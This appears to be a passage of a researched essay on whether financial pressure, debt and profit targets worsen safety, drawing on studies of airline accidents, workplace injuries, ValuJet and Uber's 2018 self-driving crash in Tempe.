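Airlines have stronger reasons to be careful than DuPont had in 1984. The victims of a crash are mostly the airline's own customers, the public hears about it the same day, and investigators publish the cause. US airlines must also disclose their finances and report their accidents, so economists can check whether safety gets worse when profits fall. The best-known study found that safety does get modestly worse, mainly at smaller airlines. A later study found that accidents are most likely when an airline is close to its profit target.

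Until 1978 the US government controlled which routes airlines flew and what they charged. Deregulation ended most of those controls and let new airlines in, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept its power over safety. The industry therefore shows what happens when competition increases while safety rules still apply to every airline.

### Thirty years of accidents at 35 airlines

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose counted an event as an accident if it involved a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. The average airline had 1.3 accidents a year and a fatal one about every six years. Rose measured profitability by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses but before interest and taxes. An airline with revenue of $1 billion and operating expenses of $950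 million has a margin of 5%.

A crash can itself reduce profits, because it leads to repairs, dearer insurance and lost passengers. Rose therefore compared each year's accidents with the margin of the year before. The model makes the expected number of accidents proportional to

**D × e^(−0.97m + other factors)**

where D is the number of flights and m is last year's margin. The other factors include the average length of a flight, the airline's experience, how much it flew abroad or in Alaska, and the year, since flying became safer over time. If the margin rises from 5% to 10%, expected accidents fall by about 5%. A rise of 7.6 percentage points, one standard deviation in these data, would take an airline from 3.42 accidents per million flights to 3.17. The estimate is not very precise. If profits made no difference, chance would still produce an effect at least this large about 7% of the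 time.

Lasting differences in management cannot be the main reason that more profitable airlines are safer. When Rose compared each airline only with its own average over the years, the estimated effect of profit became larger and more precise. Temporary problems could still be the main reason. For example, a badly handled merger might reduce profits one year and cause accidents the next, even if nobody cut spending on safety.

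Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, points out that three-quarters of Rose's data come from before deregulation. Airlines with more money may have been quicker to buy the safer second generation of jets. If so, their safety advantage would have lasted only until every airline had the new jets.

### Why smaller airlines responded more

Golbe (1986) found no clear link between profits and accidents. According to Rose's *Fear of Flying?* (1991), Golbe compared 11 major domestic airlines over 1963–66 and 1967–70. The more profitable airlines had slightly more accidents, but the difference could easily have been chance. With so few airlines and years, Golbe could have missed an effect as small as Rose's. When Rose analyzed ten-year periods separately, the margin of error doubled and the result was no longer statistically clear.

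Golbe's airlines were also large, and Rose found little effect at large airlines. The table shows the change that Rose's estimates imply when an airline's margin rises by five percentage points, comparing each airline with itself over time. Incidents are hazardous events that do not result in an accident. The incident figures cover 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986.

| Size | Flights a year | Accidents | Reported incidents |
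|---|---|---|---|
| Small (15 airlines) | Under 75,000 | −13% | −19% |
| Medium (14) | 75,000 to 225,000 | −9% | −13% |
| Large (6) | Over 225,000 | −3% (could be zero) | +4% |

The incident figures, unlike the accident figures, can rule out that all three groups respond equally, but they depend partly on what airlines choose to report. If struggling small airlines hide incidents, the true effect on them is larger than the table suggests.

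Rose suggests reasons why profits might affect safety less at large airlines. They can borrow more easily or have more money of their own, so a bad year need not affect maintenance. The FAA may watch them more closely. And because they fly so much, their accident records are better evidence of how safe they are, which makes it harder to neglect safety unnoticed.

The first of these reasons is a financing constraint, but the evidence for it is mixed. If small airlines had more incidents because they were short of cash, those with more working capital (short-term assets minus short-term debts) should have had fewer, but they reported more. Rose finds this result hard to interpret, and the accident data are too weak to separate a shortage of cash from the other explanations.

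Because of limited liability, the owners of a nearly bankrupt airline may gamble on cutting maintenance. But Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, notes that failing airlines tended to merge or sell themselves rather than close. Owners who hope to sell have a reason to avoid a crash, because it would lower the airline's price.

A 1986 survey by the pilots' union gave more direct evidence. One in ten pilots said they were frequently pressured to fly with less working equipment than the rules required. Savage and a colleague analysed the answers and found that pilots at airlines that were losing money were more likely to say that their initial training had been inadequate and that maintenance had got worse. The union was not neutral, and pilots who feared for their jobs may have judged their employers harshly. Still, they complained about areas where a company short of money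 might cut spending.

Later studies only partly support Rose's findings. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, extended the work to 2002 and again found fewer accidents at more profitable airlines. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, reports that their result, like Rose's, was clearer for regional airlines than for major ones. But Savage also describes a study of 120 Canadian airlines in which small airlines had more accidents when their margins were higher and fewer when they spent more on maintenance. This is possibly because cutting maintenance raises the margin at first, so a high margin may be a sign of neglect. Canadian airlines whose debts exceeded their assets had worse safety records, as one would expect if owners with little left to lose take more risks.

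The effect is small in absolute terms. Savage estimates that financial pressure at airlines that had recently been bankrupt led to about 2.5 extra deaths a year in the United States in the mid-1990s, assuming that Rose's result was causal and still held.

### Accidents near a profit target

Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, found instead that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. They became 7% less likely for every 10% that profits were above or below it. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes the study, which covered 133 US airlines and 915 accidents from 1990 to 2007. The pattern also held for 5,829 incidents.

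Madsen attributes this to people taking more risks when a goal is within reach, often without noticing. An airline far below its target cannot meet it this year, and one far above has already met it, so neither gains much from rushing a repair. The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012) quotes Madsen calling the effects "statistically meaningful, but still very small".

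But the study includes no direct observations of rushed repairs. An airline might also become safer because it stops flying its oldest planes when profits collapse, or because it can afford to replace them when profits soar.

Madsen and Rose agree that higher profits go with fewer accidents among airlines above their profit targets, but they disagree about airlines below them. Rose's model implies that the least profitable years are the most dangerous, while Madsen's implies that an airline is safer when its profits are far below target than when they are just below it.

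Part of the conflict could come from fitting a straight line to a curve. Suppose an airline's risk is 100 when it is on target and falls by 7 for every ten points above or below. Five airlines at −20, −10, 0, +10 and +20 would have risks of 86, 93, 100, 93 and 86. A straight line fitted to those numbers is flat, so a researcher would conclude, like Golbe, that profits don't matter. If all five airlines did ten points better, their risks would be 93, 100, 93, 86 and 79. The line would now slope downwards, as Rose's does, even though risk still depended on performance in the same way.

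This would explain Rose's result only if her airlines were usually above their targets. That seems unlikely for the small airlines in the incident data, which lost money on average, unless their targets were very low. Rose also compared each airline with its own average, which is fairly close to Madsen's comparison of airlines with their recent past. So the difference between their results can't be explained just by saying that Rose looked at the level of profits and Madsen at profits relative to a goal.

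The two studies also covered different periods and airlines, and people within an airline may respond differently to bad results. The business school INSEAD describes research by Henrich Greve and Vibha Gaba, who found that underperforming airlines were more likely to replace aircraft to improve safety. Top managers make those decisions and know that a crash could put a weak company out of business. A maintenance supervisor with a tight budget might still put off repairs. If both happened in the same airline, its accident rate would depend on which had the larger effect. Researchers could test for both patterns in the same airlines, using separate data on aircraft purchases and maintenance.

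### The airlines that deregulation created

Accidents did not rise after the US deregulated airlines in 1978, as they should have if competition by itself made airlines careless. Rose reports that the accident rate was 54% lower in the decade after deregulation than in the decade before. Accidents that began with equipment failure, the kind that skimping on maintenance would cause, fell even more. Better technology may have hidden some harm from competition, and Savage finds that accidents per flight stopped falling around 1980. But deaths per mile continued their earlier decline until at least the mid-1990s, so a large effect is unlikely.

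In a study that Rose discusses, Barnett and Higgins (1989) calculated a passenger's risk of death on a domestic jet flight between 1979 and 1986. The risk was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000, or nearly 14 times as high, on 19 new ones.

The second figure is based on only three fatal accidents, each at a different one of the 19 airlines. If the new airlines had been safe enough to average one fatal accident between them in that period, there would still have been about an 8% chance of three or more. Their true risk could therefore have been a third of the measured risk, though that would still be more than four times the risk on established airlines.

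Most studies found that the new airlines' rate for all accidents was no higher than that of established airlines, and one found it was less than half as high. The results also depend on which airlines count as new. World Airways, which Rose calls World Airlines, had two accidents on very few flights, giving it a fatal accident rate of 51 per million. Researchers classed it as new because it had just begun scheduled service, but it had flown charters for years.

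Inexperience could explain why new airlines did worse on fatal accidents than on accidents in general. They had 0.60 pilot-error accidents per million flights, compared with 0.16 for the old major airlines. In Rose's data, airlines that had flown more miles had fewer fatal accidents, but there was no clear difference in total accidents. If inexperience is the cause, growth might be dangerous even for a company with plenty of money, because it has to hire and train people faster than they can gain experience.

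The next wave of entrants had a worse record. For 1991 to 1995, Savage counted 7.6 accidents and incidents per 100,000 flights at new jet airlines and 5.1 at established ones. New airlines did better on pilot deviations (breaches of flying rules). The comparison does not adjust for routes or aircraft. If being new caused the higher accident rate, it led to about 1.3 additional deaths a year.

GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, also found higher average accident rates at new airlines. It recommended watching these airlines closely in their first years, but did not conclude that they were unsafe. At the time, FAA policy did not require inspectors to treat them differently from established airlines.

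### ValuJet

ValuJet began flying from Atlanta in 1993 and sold cheap tickets. On 11 May 1996 one of its planes caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The plane was carrying chemical oxygen generators as cargo, and at least one had gone off in the hold. These canisters supply oxygen to passengers' masks in an emergency and get very hot when they work.

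The generators came from SabreTech, a contractor that was overhauling three aircraft for ValuJet. The official NTSB report, *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), lists three probable causes: SabreTech had not packed or labelled the generators properly, ValuJet had not supervised its contractors, and the FAA had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold.

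ValuJet first inspected SabreTech's Miami site in February 1994, mainly to check its layout and technical capacity. It did not carry out an in-depth audit until February 1996. The audit found unlabelled spray bottles and poor records of scrapped parts, among other problems, and ValuJet asked for a written response within 30 days. Some problems remained when ValuJet's staff returned in March. ValuJet wrote again in April, but had received no written reply when the plane crashed. It had scheduled the next audit for no later than April 1998.

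ValuJet had three representatives watching the work, two of them hired from consulting firms. The contract did not allow them to supervise SabreTech's mechanics. The generators lacked safety caps, and one representative told investigators that nobody had mentioned caps during the daily calls with ValuJet's headquarters.

ValuJet's own rules on hazardous materials were also confused. Its policy was not to carry them, yet three weeks before the crash it added instructions to its maintenance manual for shipping some hazardous aircraft parts, though not oxygen generators. The dispatcher on duty believed the airline could carry its own hazardous parts, while the manager who had developed ramp staff training said it carried none.

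The FAA inspector responsible for ValuJet's maintenance was worried about keeping up with the airline's rapid growth, so the manager of the Atlanta office asked for more inspectors. The FAA refused because its staffing model showed that the office needed no more people and might already have too many. The manager said the model did not account for an airline's rapid growth.

The NTSB found that ValuJet relied on contractors without checking them properly, and that its inspectors could not keep pace. These findings do not establish that ValuJet put growth before safety, because they do not show that its managers weighed the cost of better supervision and decided against it. The failure may have been what Savage calls "involuntary", since new airlines can aim for normal safety and misjudge what it takes. We also cannot tell from a single crash how much growth contributed.

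The missing smoke detectors had less to do with growth. No rule required them in such holds, so an airline that installed them would have taken on a cost its competitors could avoid, for a safety measure passengers could not see.

After the crash, reports of poor maintenance and earlier in-flight problems led to the suspension of ValuJet's flights, and senior FAA officials retired or resigned. ValuJet resumed flying later that year. In 1997 it merged with the owner of a smaller airline, AirTran, and took the AirTran name.

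### What a crash costs an airline

Most airlines lose much less after a crash than ValuJet, whose name did not survive. Rose reviews two studies that compared airlines' share prices before and after fatal accidents. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) examined 62 accidents with passengers aboard between 1962 and 1985. The airline's shares fell by 1.5% on average over two days, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Mitchell and Maloney (1989) examined 34 accidents due to pilot error and found a fall of 2.3%, or up to $31 million.

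Airlines usually had insurance for damaged aircraft and claims from victims, so these losses mostly reflect what investors expected to happen later. Mitchell and Maloney attributed between a third and a half of the losses to higher insurance premiums. Loss of reputation accounted for at most the remainder. The losses were about half as large after accidents that were not the airline's fault, but the data cannot show whether investors treated the two kinds of accident differently.

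Passengers seem to forget crashes quickly. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that crashes before deregulation caused almost no loss of demand. For 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, they estimated that airlines lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, but even this could have been due to chance. The estimate implies a revenue loss of over $100 million per crash, much more than the fall in the total value of the airline's shares, and the airlines that lost the most revenue were not the ones whose shares fell furthest.

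The share price gives airlines only a weak incentive to reduce risk, as a rough calculation shows. In the mid-1990s, large US airlines had 0.34 fatal accidents per million flights, according to Savage, so an airline with 100,000 flights a year would expect one every 29 years. If each accident cost its shareholders $31 million, halving the risk would save them about $500,000 a year, or $5 a flight. Better training or maintenance could easily cost more than that.

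Passengers would struggle to notice a careless airline. An airline that doubled its risk of a fatal accident would still have a 71% chance of going five years without one, compared with 84% at the normal level of risk, and it would keep the money it saved on safety. Savage argues that because passengers cannot tell how safe an airline is, airlines don't try to be safer than their rivals either.

But reputation could still matter despite the small reaction to the average crash. As Rose explains, passengers know that even a careful airline can have an accident, so one crash need not change their opinion of it. They might still abandon an airline they discovered to be reckless, and if fear of that keeps airlines careful, there would be few such cases to study.

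The largest losses came when regulators intervened. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its market value in four days, and another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. ValuJet also lost all its business for a time because it had to stop flying, whatever passengers thought of it. Grounding an airline can put its entire franchise value at risk, but the threat discourages carelessness only if managers expect the regulator to act before a crash as well as after one.

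## Workplace injuries in firms short of cash or close to an earnings target

The airline data were too limited to show whether struggling carriers had more accidents because they were short of cash. Workplace injuries offer a better test because they are far more common than plane crashes and happen in every industry. Injuries tend to rise when firms take on debt or lose cash. But they are also more common in firms that only just meet stock analysts' profit forecasts, which may not be short of money.

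### Why safety is easy to cut

Suppose a machine guard costs $100,000 and will save a firm $130,000, in today's money, by preventing injuries. The firm also has a rush order that needs $100,000 of materials and will bring in $150,000. If the firm can borrow cheaply, it will pay for both. If it has only $100,000 and can't borrow, it will take the order, because the order brings in $20,000 more than the guard would save. The firm then faces a financing constraint, which makes each dollar of its cash worth $1.50, so λ in the decision rule is 1.5.

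Safety spending is also easy to cut because its benefits are hard to see. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied workplaces with an average of 4.1 injuries a year per 100 employees, or about two a year in a workplace of 50. A $100,000 machine guard that prevented a tenth of those injuries would prevent about one every five years, and nobody could tell which one. Cancelling the guard would save the $100,000 immediately.

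Much of the spending that prevents injuries looks like ordinary operating costs, such as replacing worn parts, paying overtime so that employees can attend training, and leaving a faulty machine idle until someone repairs it. Companies rarely track the total, but the oil driller Patterson-UTI estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety between 2001 and 2010, equal to 7% of its total income. Inspectors are unlikely to notice if a firm cuts back, since they visited fewer than 1.2% of American worksites in 2012.

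Firms short of money also do less to protect themselves against financial losses. An airline, for example, can hedge against rising fuel prices by signing a contract that pays out if the price goes up. Rampini and Viswanathan (2010), in *Collateral, Risk Management, and the Distribution of Debt Capacity*, explain why firms short of money may hedge least, although economists used to expect them to hedge most because a bad year would hurt them most. Loans and hedges both require collateral that the other party can seize if the firm doesn't pay, so a firm that hedges has less collateral left for borrowing. Suppose an airline has $10 million of collateral and can earn 20% a year on new planes. If it uses $2 million of the collateral to back a hedge, it can borrow $2 million less for planes and gives up $400,000 a year. An airline that already has all the planes it needs gives up almost nothing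 by hedging.

Hedging therefore costs most for productive firms with little capital, as many growing firms are. In *Dynamic Risk Management*, Rampini, Sufi and Viswanathan (2012) found that, as predicted, more financially constrained airlines hedged less of their fuel purchases than others, and the same airline hedged less when its own constraints were tighter.

A growing firm can't spend the same money on preventing injuries and on expansion. Rampini and Viswanathan describe much the same choice for hedging, though they did not study accidents. Firms may be even less willing to spend on safety than on hedging, because an employer bears only part of the cost of an injury, while an airline bears the whole cost of a rise in fuel prices.

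### Debt, cash and injuries at 2,251 companies

Cohn and Wardlaw used a government survey that collects the injury logs American employers must keep. They matched the logs to the accounts of 2,251 companies from 2002 to 2009, which gave them about 44,000 annual records from 25,380 workplaces. Nearly 8,000 of those workplaces appeared more than once, so Cohn and Wardlaw could compare injuries at the same workplace between years when its parent company had more debt and years when it had less.

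When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. At average injury rates, that is slightly less than one extra injury a year at a site with 350 employees. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%. Debt in the previous two years predicted injuries but future debt did not, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the debt.

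The results for cash were weaker. Companies with more cash had safer workplaces, but the same workplace did not become measurably safer when its parent company had more cash. Well-run companies may simply have both more cash and fewer injuries.

Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 the US government let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. They brought back $312 billion.
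- Lending dried up from August 2007, so companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due had trouble replacing it.
- The price of oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, then fell sharply. Higher prices gave oil producers more cash to spend on their workplaces outside the oil business.

In each case, they compared the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. The table shows their estimates converted into percentages of the average injury rate. The last column scales up the effect to a change in cash flow of about 15% of a company's assets, which is again one standard deviation.

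| Event | Effect on cash | Change in injuries | Scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday | More | −2.4% | −8.7% |
| Credit freeze | Less | +2.8% | +9.3% |
| Oil price doubles | More | −2.2% | −8.4% |

Cohn and Wardlaw report a scaled-up figure of 11.9% for the credit freeze, but their coefficient implies 9.3%. They also urge caution about this column because they had to estimate how much cash each company gained or lost.

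Extra cash reduced injuries more at companies with more debt. This supports the idea that financing constraints limit safety spending, because a company that could borrow what it needed would have no reason to wait for a windfall before fixing a machine.

### Other explanations for the pattern

The evidence from the three events varies in strength. The tax holiday offers the best comparison, since injuries at the two groups of workplaces had followed almost identical trends beforehand. But when Cohn and Wardlaw compared only workplaces in the same industry, their main estimate was similar in size but too imprecise to rule out zero. The oil comparison covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. In the credit freeze comparison, the two groups were in quite different industries, and their injury rates were already diverging before the freeze. Cohn and Wardlaw repeated that comparison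 12 times, matching workplaces on a different characteristic each time, and found a clear rise in injuries in all but one.

They concede that the link between debt and injuries is not strong evidence of cause and effect. Heavy machinery is dangerous and also makes good collateral, so firms that use a lot of it may borrow more. Bad managers may both waste money and neglect safety. A fast-growing firm may run short of cash while its new employees, who are inexperienced or overworked, get hurt more often, and lending the firm money would not make them more experienced.

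Hidden differences between firms could explain any one of these results, but they are unlikely to have produced the same pattern after a tax change, a credit freeze and a swing in the oil price. Cohn and Wardlaw conclude that financing constraints are the most likely explanation. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but its size remains uncertain.

Injuries also seem to be expensive for employers. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was 6.1% lower after a year in which its injury rate was one standard deviation higher. They put the cost at about $99,000 per injury, including lost production and the higher wages that people demand for dangerous work. The true figure may be higher, because the coefficient they report, 2.715, implies about $123,000. (Their figure of $99,000 requires a coefficient of 2.175, so two digits may have been swapped.) Bad management could again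 explain part of the link. But if injuries cost this much, constrained firms are passing up safety measures that would have made money for their shareholders.

### Pressure from lenders

Debt can also make managers more careful. A manager who fears bankruptcy may want to avoid an expensive accident, and lenders may watch the firm closely. In *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, Golbe and Filer examined 5,492 government safety inspections at 793 plants between 1972 and 1987. Plants whose owners had higher profit margins had fewer serious violations. Among owners with low margins, those with more debt also had fewer violations, but this difference shrank as margins rose.

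The finding that more debt goes with fewer violations is the opposite of what one would expect if indebted owners were gambling with their lenders' money. Golbe and Filer point out that only about a tenth of firms in financial distress go on to liquidate, so shareholders often still have something to protect. But the finding depends on an adjustment for lasting differences between plants. Without that adjustment, more debt goes with more violations. Owners that were losing money account for just over 3% of the inspections.

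Golbe and Filer counted violations while Cohn and Wardlaw counted injuries, which may explain part of the disagreement. An inspector can easily check whether a machine has a guard, but not whether an employee is exhausted after a month of overtime. A firm short of money might keep the guard but cut training, which could increase injuries without increasing the violations inspectors find.

Lenders gain more direct influence when a borrower breaks a covenant, a condition in the loan contract. A covenant might require the firm's assets to exceed its debts by a certain amount. If the firm falls short by even a dollar, the lender can demand early repayment, and it can use that threat to make the firm pay more interest or spend less. Firms just below the required amount are otherwise much like firms just above it, so comparing the two groups should show how lenders' power affects safety.

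Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar (2023), in *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety*, made this comparison for 2,049 American companies between 2000 and 2017. Safety violations rose by 22% in the year after a firm breached a debt covenant, or by 25% among firms close to the covenant's limit. These violations are cases brought by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, although the paper calls them "accidents". Such cases might rise partly because employees who fear for their jobs complain more. Actual injuries also rose in a separate dataset, which comes mostly from dangerous industries.

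Chatterjee and colleagues found a clear effect at companies without a credit rating, which have fewer ways to borrow, and no clear effect at companies with one. But the two estimates are too close to establish a real difference. The comparison between companies with high and low debt shows a similar pattern, and strong unions seem to have limited the harm.

The average company in the study paid only $5,591 a year in penalties for safety violations. Chatterjee and colleagues report that penalties rose by 83% after a breach, although the coefficient they give would normally mean a rise of about 15%. Even an 83% increase would add less than $5,000 a year to the average company's penalties, which would matter little to a lender worried about a loan of millions.

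### Pressure from the stock market

In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Cohn and Wardlaw mention it as an example of the effects of budget constraints, because investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. BP was one of the world's largest oil companies and could easily have borrowed the price of a valve, but a manager may have a tight budget even when the company has plenty of money.

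Profit forecasts are one source of such pressure, because investors can react badly when a listed company earns less in a quarter than analysts predicted. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found more injuries at companies that met or just beat their forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. According to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*, about one worker in 24 was injured in the first group, compared with one in 27 in the second. For a company with 10,000 workers, that is a difference of about 46 injuries a year.

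Some companies probably met their forecasts by taking risks with safety. Injuries were more common at companies that had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and at those where each employee produced more. The pattern resembles Madsen's finding that airlines had the most accidents when they were close to their profit targets. A shortage of cash alone doesn't explain it, because one would then expect the companies that missed their forecasts to have the most injuries.

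In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel report that the link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation (the insurance that pays injured employees), and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers evidently took fewer risks with safety when an injury would hurt the company in ways they could foresee.

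*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, particularly where internal oversight of managers is weak. Executives at these companies also talked about safety more often in calls with investors. Analysts may therefore improve safety by asking about injuries, even if pressure to meet their quarterly forecasts makes it worse.

### When companies leave or join the stock market

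A private-equity buyout removes a company from the stock market and usually loads it with debt. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied buyouts of American listed companies between 1997 and 2007. They found that injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% compared with similar workplaces in the same industries, although debt alone should have raised them. The improvement began in the second year and lasted until at least the fourth. Surprise inspections also uncovered fewer serious violations, so the companies weren't just hiding injuries.

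Debt still seems to have done some harm, because injuries fell less in buyouts that involved more borrowing, but something else must have outweighed it. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that new owners collected more information, monitored operations more closely and focused on the company's main business. Owners may also have gained from the improvement, since companies whose injury rates fell more were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for private-equity investors to sell.

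Relief from pressure to meet quarterly forecasts may also have helped. Injuries fell most at companies that many analysts followed, whose shareholders traded often, and whose accounts suggested managers had been inflating profits. In a draft of *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) reported no decline in injuries after buyouts of companies that were already private. In the later version, they call any conclusion about short-term pressure speculative because listed and private companies differ in many other ways.

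Coal mines provide evidence in the other direction. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, followed American mines that listed companies bought or whose owners went public. Coal production per hour rose by 13%, worth about $3.2 million a year to the average mine. Violations that inspectors considered unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, and Gilje and Wittry also report a fourfold increase in deaths relative to the average mine. They found no increase in the most obviously dangerous violations. The new owners seem to have accepted more of the risks that usually cause no harm but occasionally kill someone.

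The extra coal and the extra violations all came in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry argue that shareholders of a listed company can't easily tell bad luck from bad management, so when prices fall its managers push for output to protect their jobs. A private owner who runs the mine knows why profits are down. Listed companies can usually raise money more easily than private ones, so a lack of finance probably doesn't explain the difference. But falling prices do reduce a listed company's cash, so a shortage of money may have played some part.

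The regulator's presence also had more effect on mines owned by listed companies. When its offices moved further away, these mines produced more coal and committed more violations, while output and violations at privately owned mines did not change.

### Do firms that injure workers survive longer?

Whether workplace safety pays for itself, as its advocates often argue, depends on how much each injury costs to prevent. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Getting Workplace Safety Right* cites an official estimate that injuries and illnesses cost American businesses about $170 billion a year, or roughly $60,000 for each of the 2.8 million nonfatal injuries in 2014. We can't tell from that total how many injuries are cheap to prevent. A company that can prevent an injury for $20,000 should clearly do so, but if the next one would cost $200,000 to prevent, the company loses money by preventing it,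 even if the injury would cost the worker far more.

In *The tension between worker safety and organization survival*, Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020) tested the argument on more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years. They treated an organisation as less safe if its workers had claimed for disabling injuries, meaning those that caused at least three days off work or were likely to be permanent. Organisations with claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. Most of the team had expected safer organisations to last longer.

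The advantage was greatest for large, old organisations. Organisations with more than 100 employees did better with claims than without them until the claims reached about $9 million a quarter, which is rare. Those with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing. High claims were more likely to threaten the survival of young, small or fast-growing organisations, which therefore had more reason to prevent injuries but probably less money to do so.

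A busy firm is likely to have more injuries and less likely to close, so a link between injuries and survival doesn't show that hurting people keeps a firm alive. Pagell and colleagues adjusted for growth, industry and output per worker, but sometimes had to use rough proxies. A lack of claims is also weak evidence that a small firm is careful. At the average rate of serious injuries in Cohn and Wardlaw's data, a firm with ten employees has an 88% chance of having none in a year, even if it takes no special care. Nobody observed what the organisations spent on safety.

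The Oregon data undermine the idea that the market reliably drives out unsafe employers. This is compatible with Cohn and Wardlaw's finding that injuries reduce a company's value, since a company can lose 6% of its value without being in danger of closing. Earlier work by members of the team that studied the Oregon data showed that some firms are both safe and competitive, but such firms are not the norm. *Are safety and operational effectiveness contradictory requirements* suggests that firms achieve both when they manage safety and production together instead of leaving them to separate departments.

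### Growing firms with and without money, and mature firms

A growth-stage firm with little capital has the clearest financial reason to neglect safety. It can earn a lot by expanding, and every dollar it spends on prevention delays that expansion. A large claim would also hurt it most, so it may neglect safety more because it lacks money than because it doesn't care. If so, a loan or grant for safety equipment could help, whereas a fine would leave it with even less cash.

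A growth-stage firm with billions in the bank cannot use the same argument as an excuse. Its λ is close to one, so more money should make little difference to safety. Its staff may still be inexperienced, as at the new airlines, or its managers may be rushing to meet a target, perhaps a launch date or a number of customers rather than quarterly profit. None of these studies measured that kind of pressure, and they contain few firms of this type. Half of the company accounts in Cohn and Wardlaw's data show assets of more than $4 billion, and most of those companies were probably well established.

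A mature listed firm can usually afford to prevent injuries and can survive the ones it fails to prevent. Its managers are most likely to take risks with safety when profits are just short of a forecast or when falling prices make them look incompetent. More profit would help only if it put the firm well above the forecast, and analysts would soon raise their forecasts. Unions, more expensive compensation insurance and the threat of losing government contracts all seem to have worked better, and inspectors who were close enough to visit kept mines owned by listed firms safer.

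## Driverless taxis: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

The studies of workplace injuries covered few growth-stage firms with plenty of money. Developers of driverless taxis fit that description, since they spent billions of dollars for years before earning much from passengers. Uber was losing money and hoped that driverless cars would fix its finances. General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns Waymo. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a street in 2023. Uber and Cruise later stopped developing driverless taxis. Waymo is still expanding and reports far fewer injuries than human drivers cause over the same distance.

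Patient capital, meaning money from investors who will wait many years for a return, probably helped Waymo. It is a popular explanation, but three companies are too few to prove it, and Waymo has had serious safety problems of its own since it began to grow quickly.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The federal investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's data to reconstruct the last six seconds before the impact.

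The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had also not programmed the software to anticipate people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its human operators to watch for them.

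The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time it ended, even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not have prevented the collision. Uber had designed the car to sound a warning and slow gradually in that situation instead of braking hard. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

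The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of the simulations and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber had solved both problems by the time it resumed testing nine months after the crash.

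That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on the software. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more test cars. Cruise still used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber also had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

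Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management. The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

Putting a second operator in each car would have added little to the cost of Uber's self-driving effort. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe. Assuming each cost $60,000 a year, doubling their number would have cost about $15 million a year. Efrati's *Infighting, 'Busywork,' Missed Warnings* reports that the whole effort cost $2.5 billion over about five years. That is an average of $500 million a year, so the extra operators would have added about 3%.

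### Deadlines at Uber

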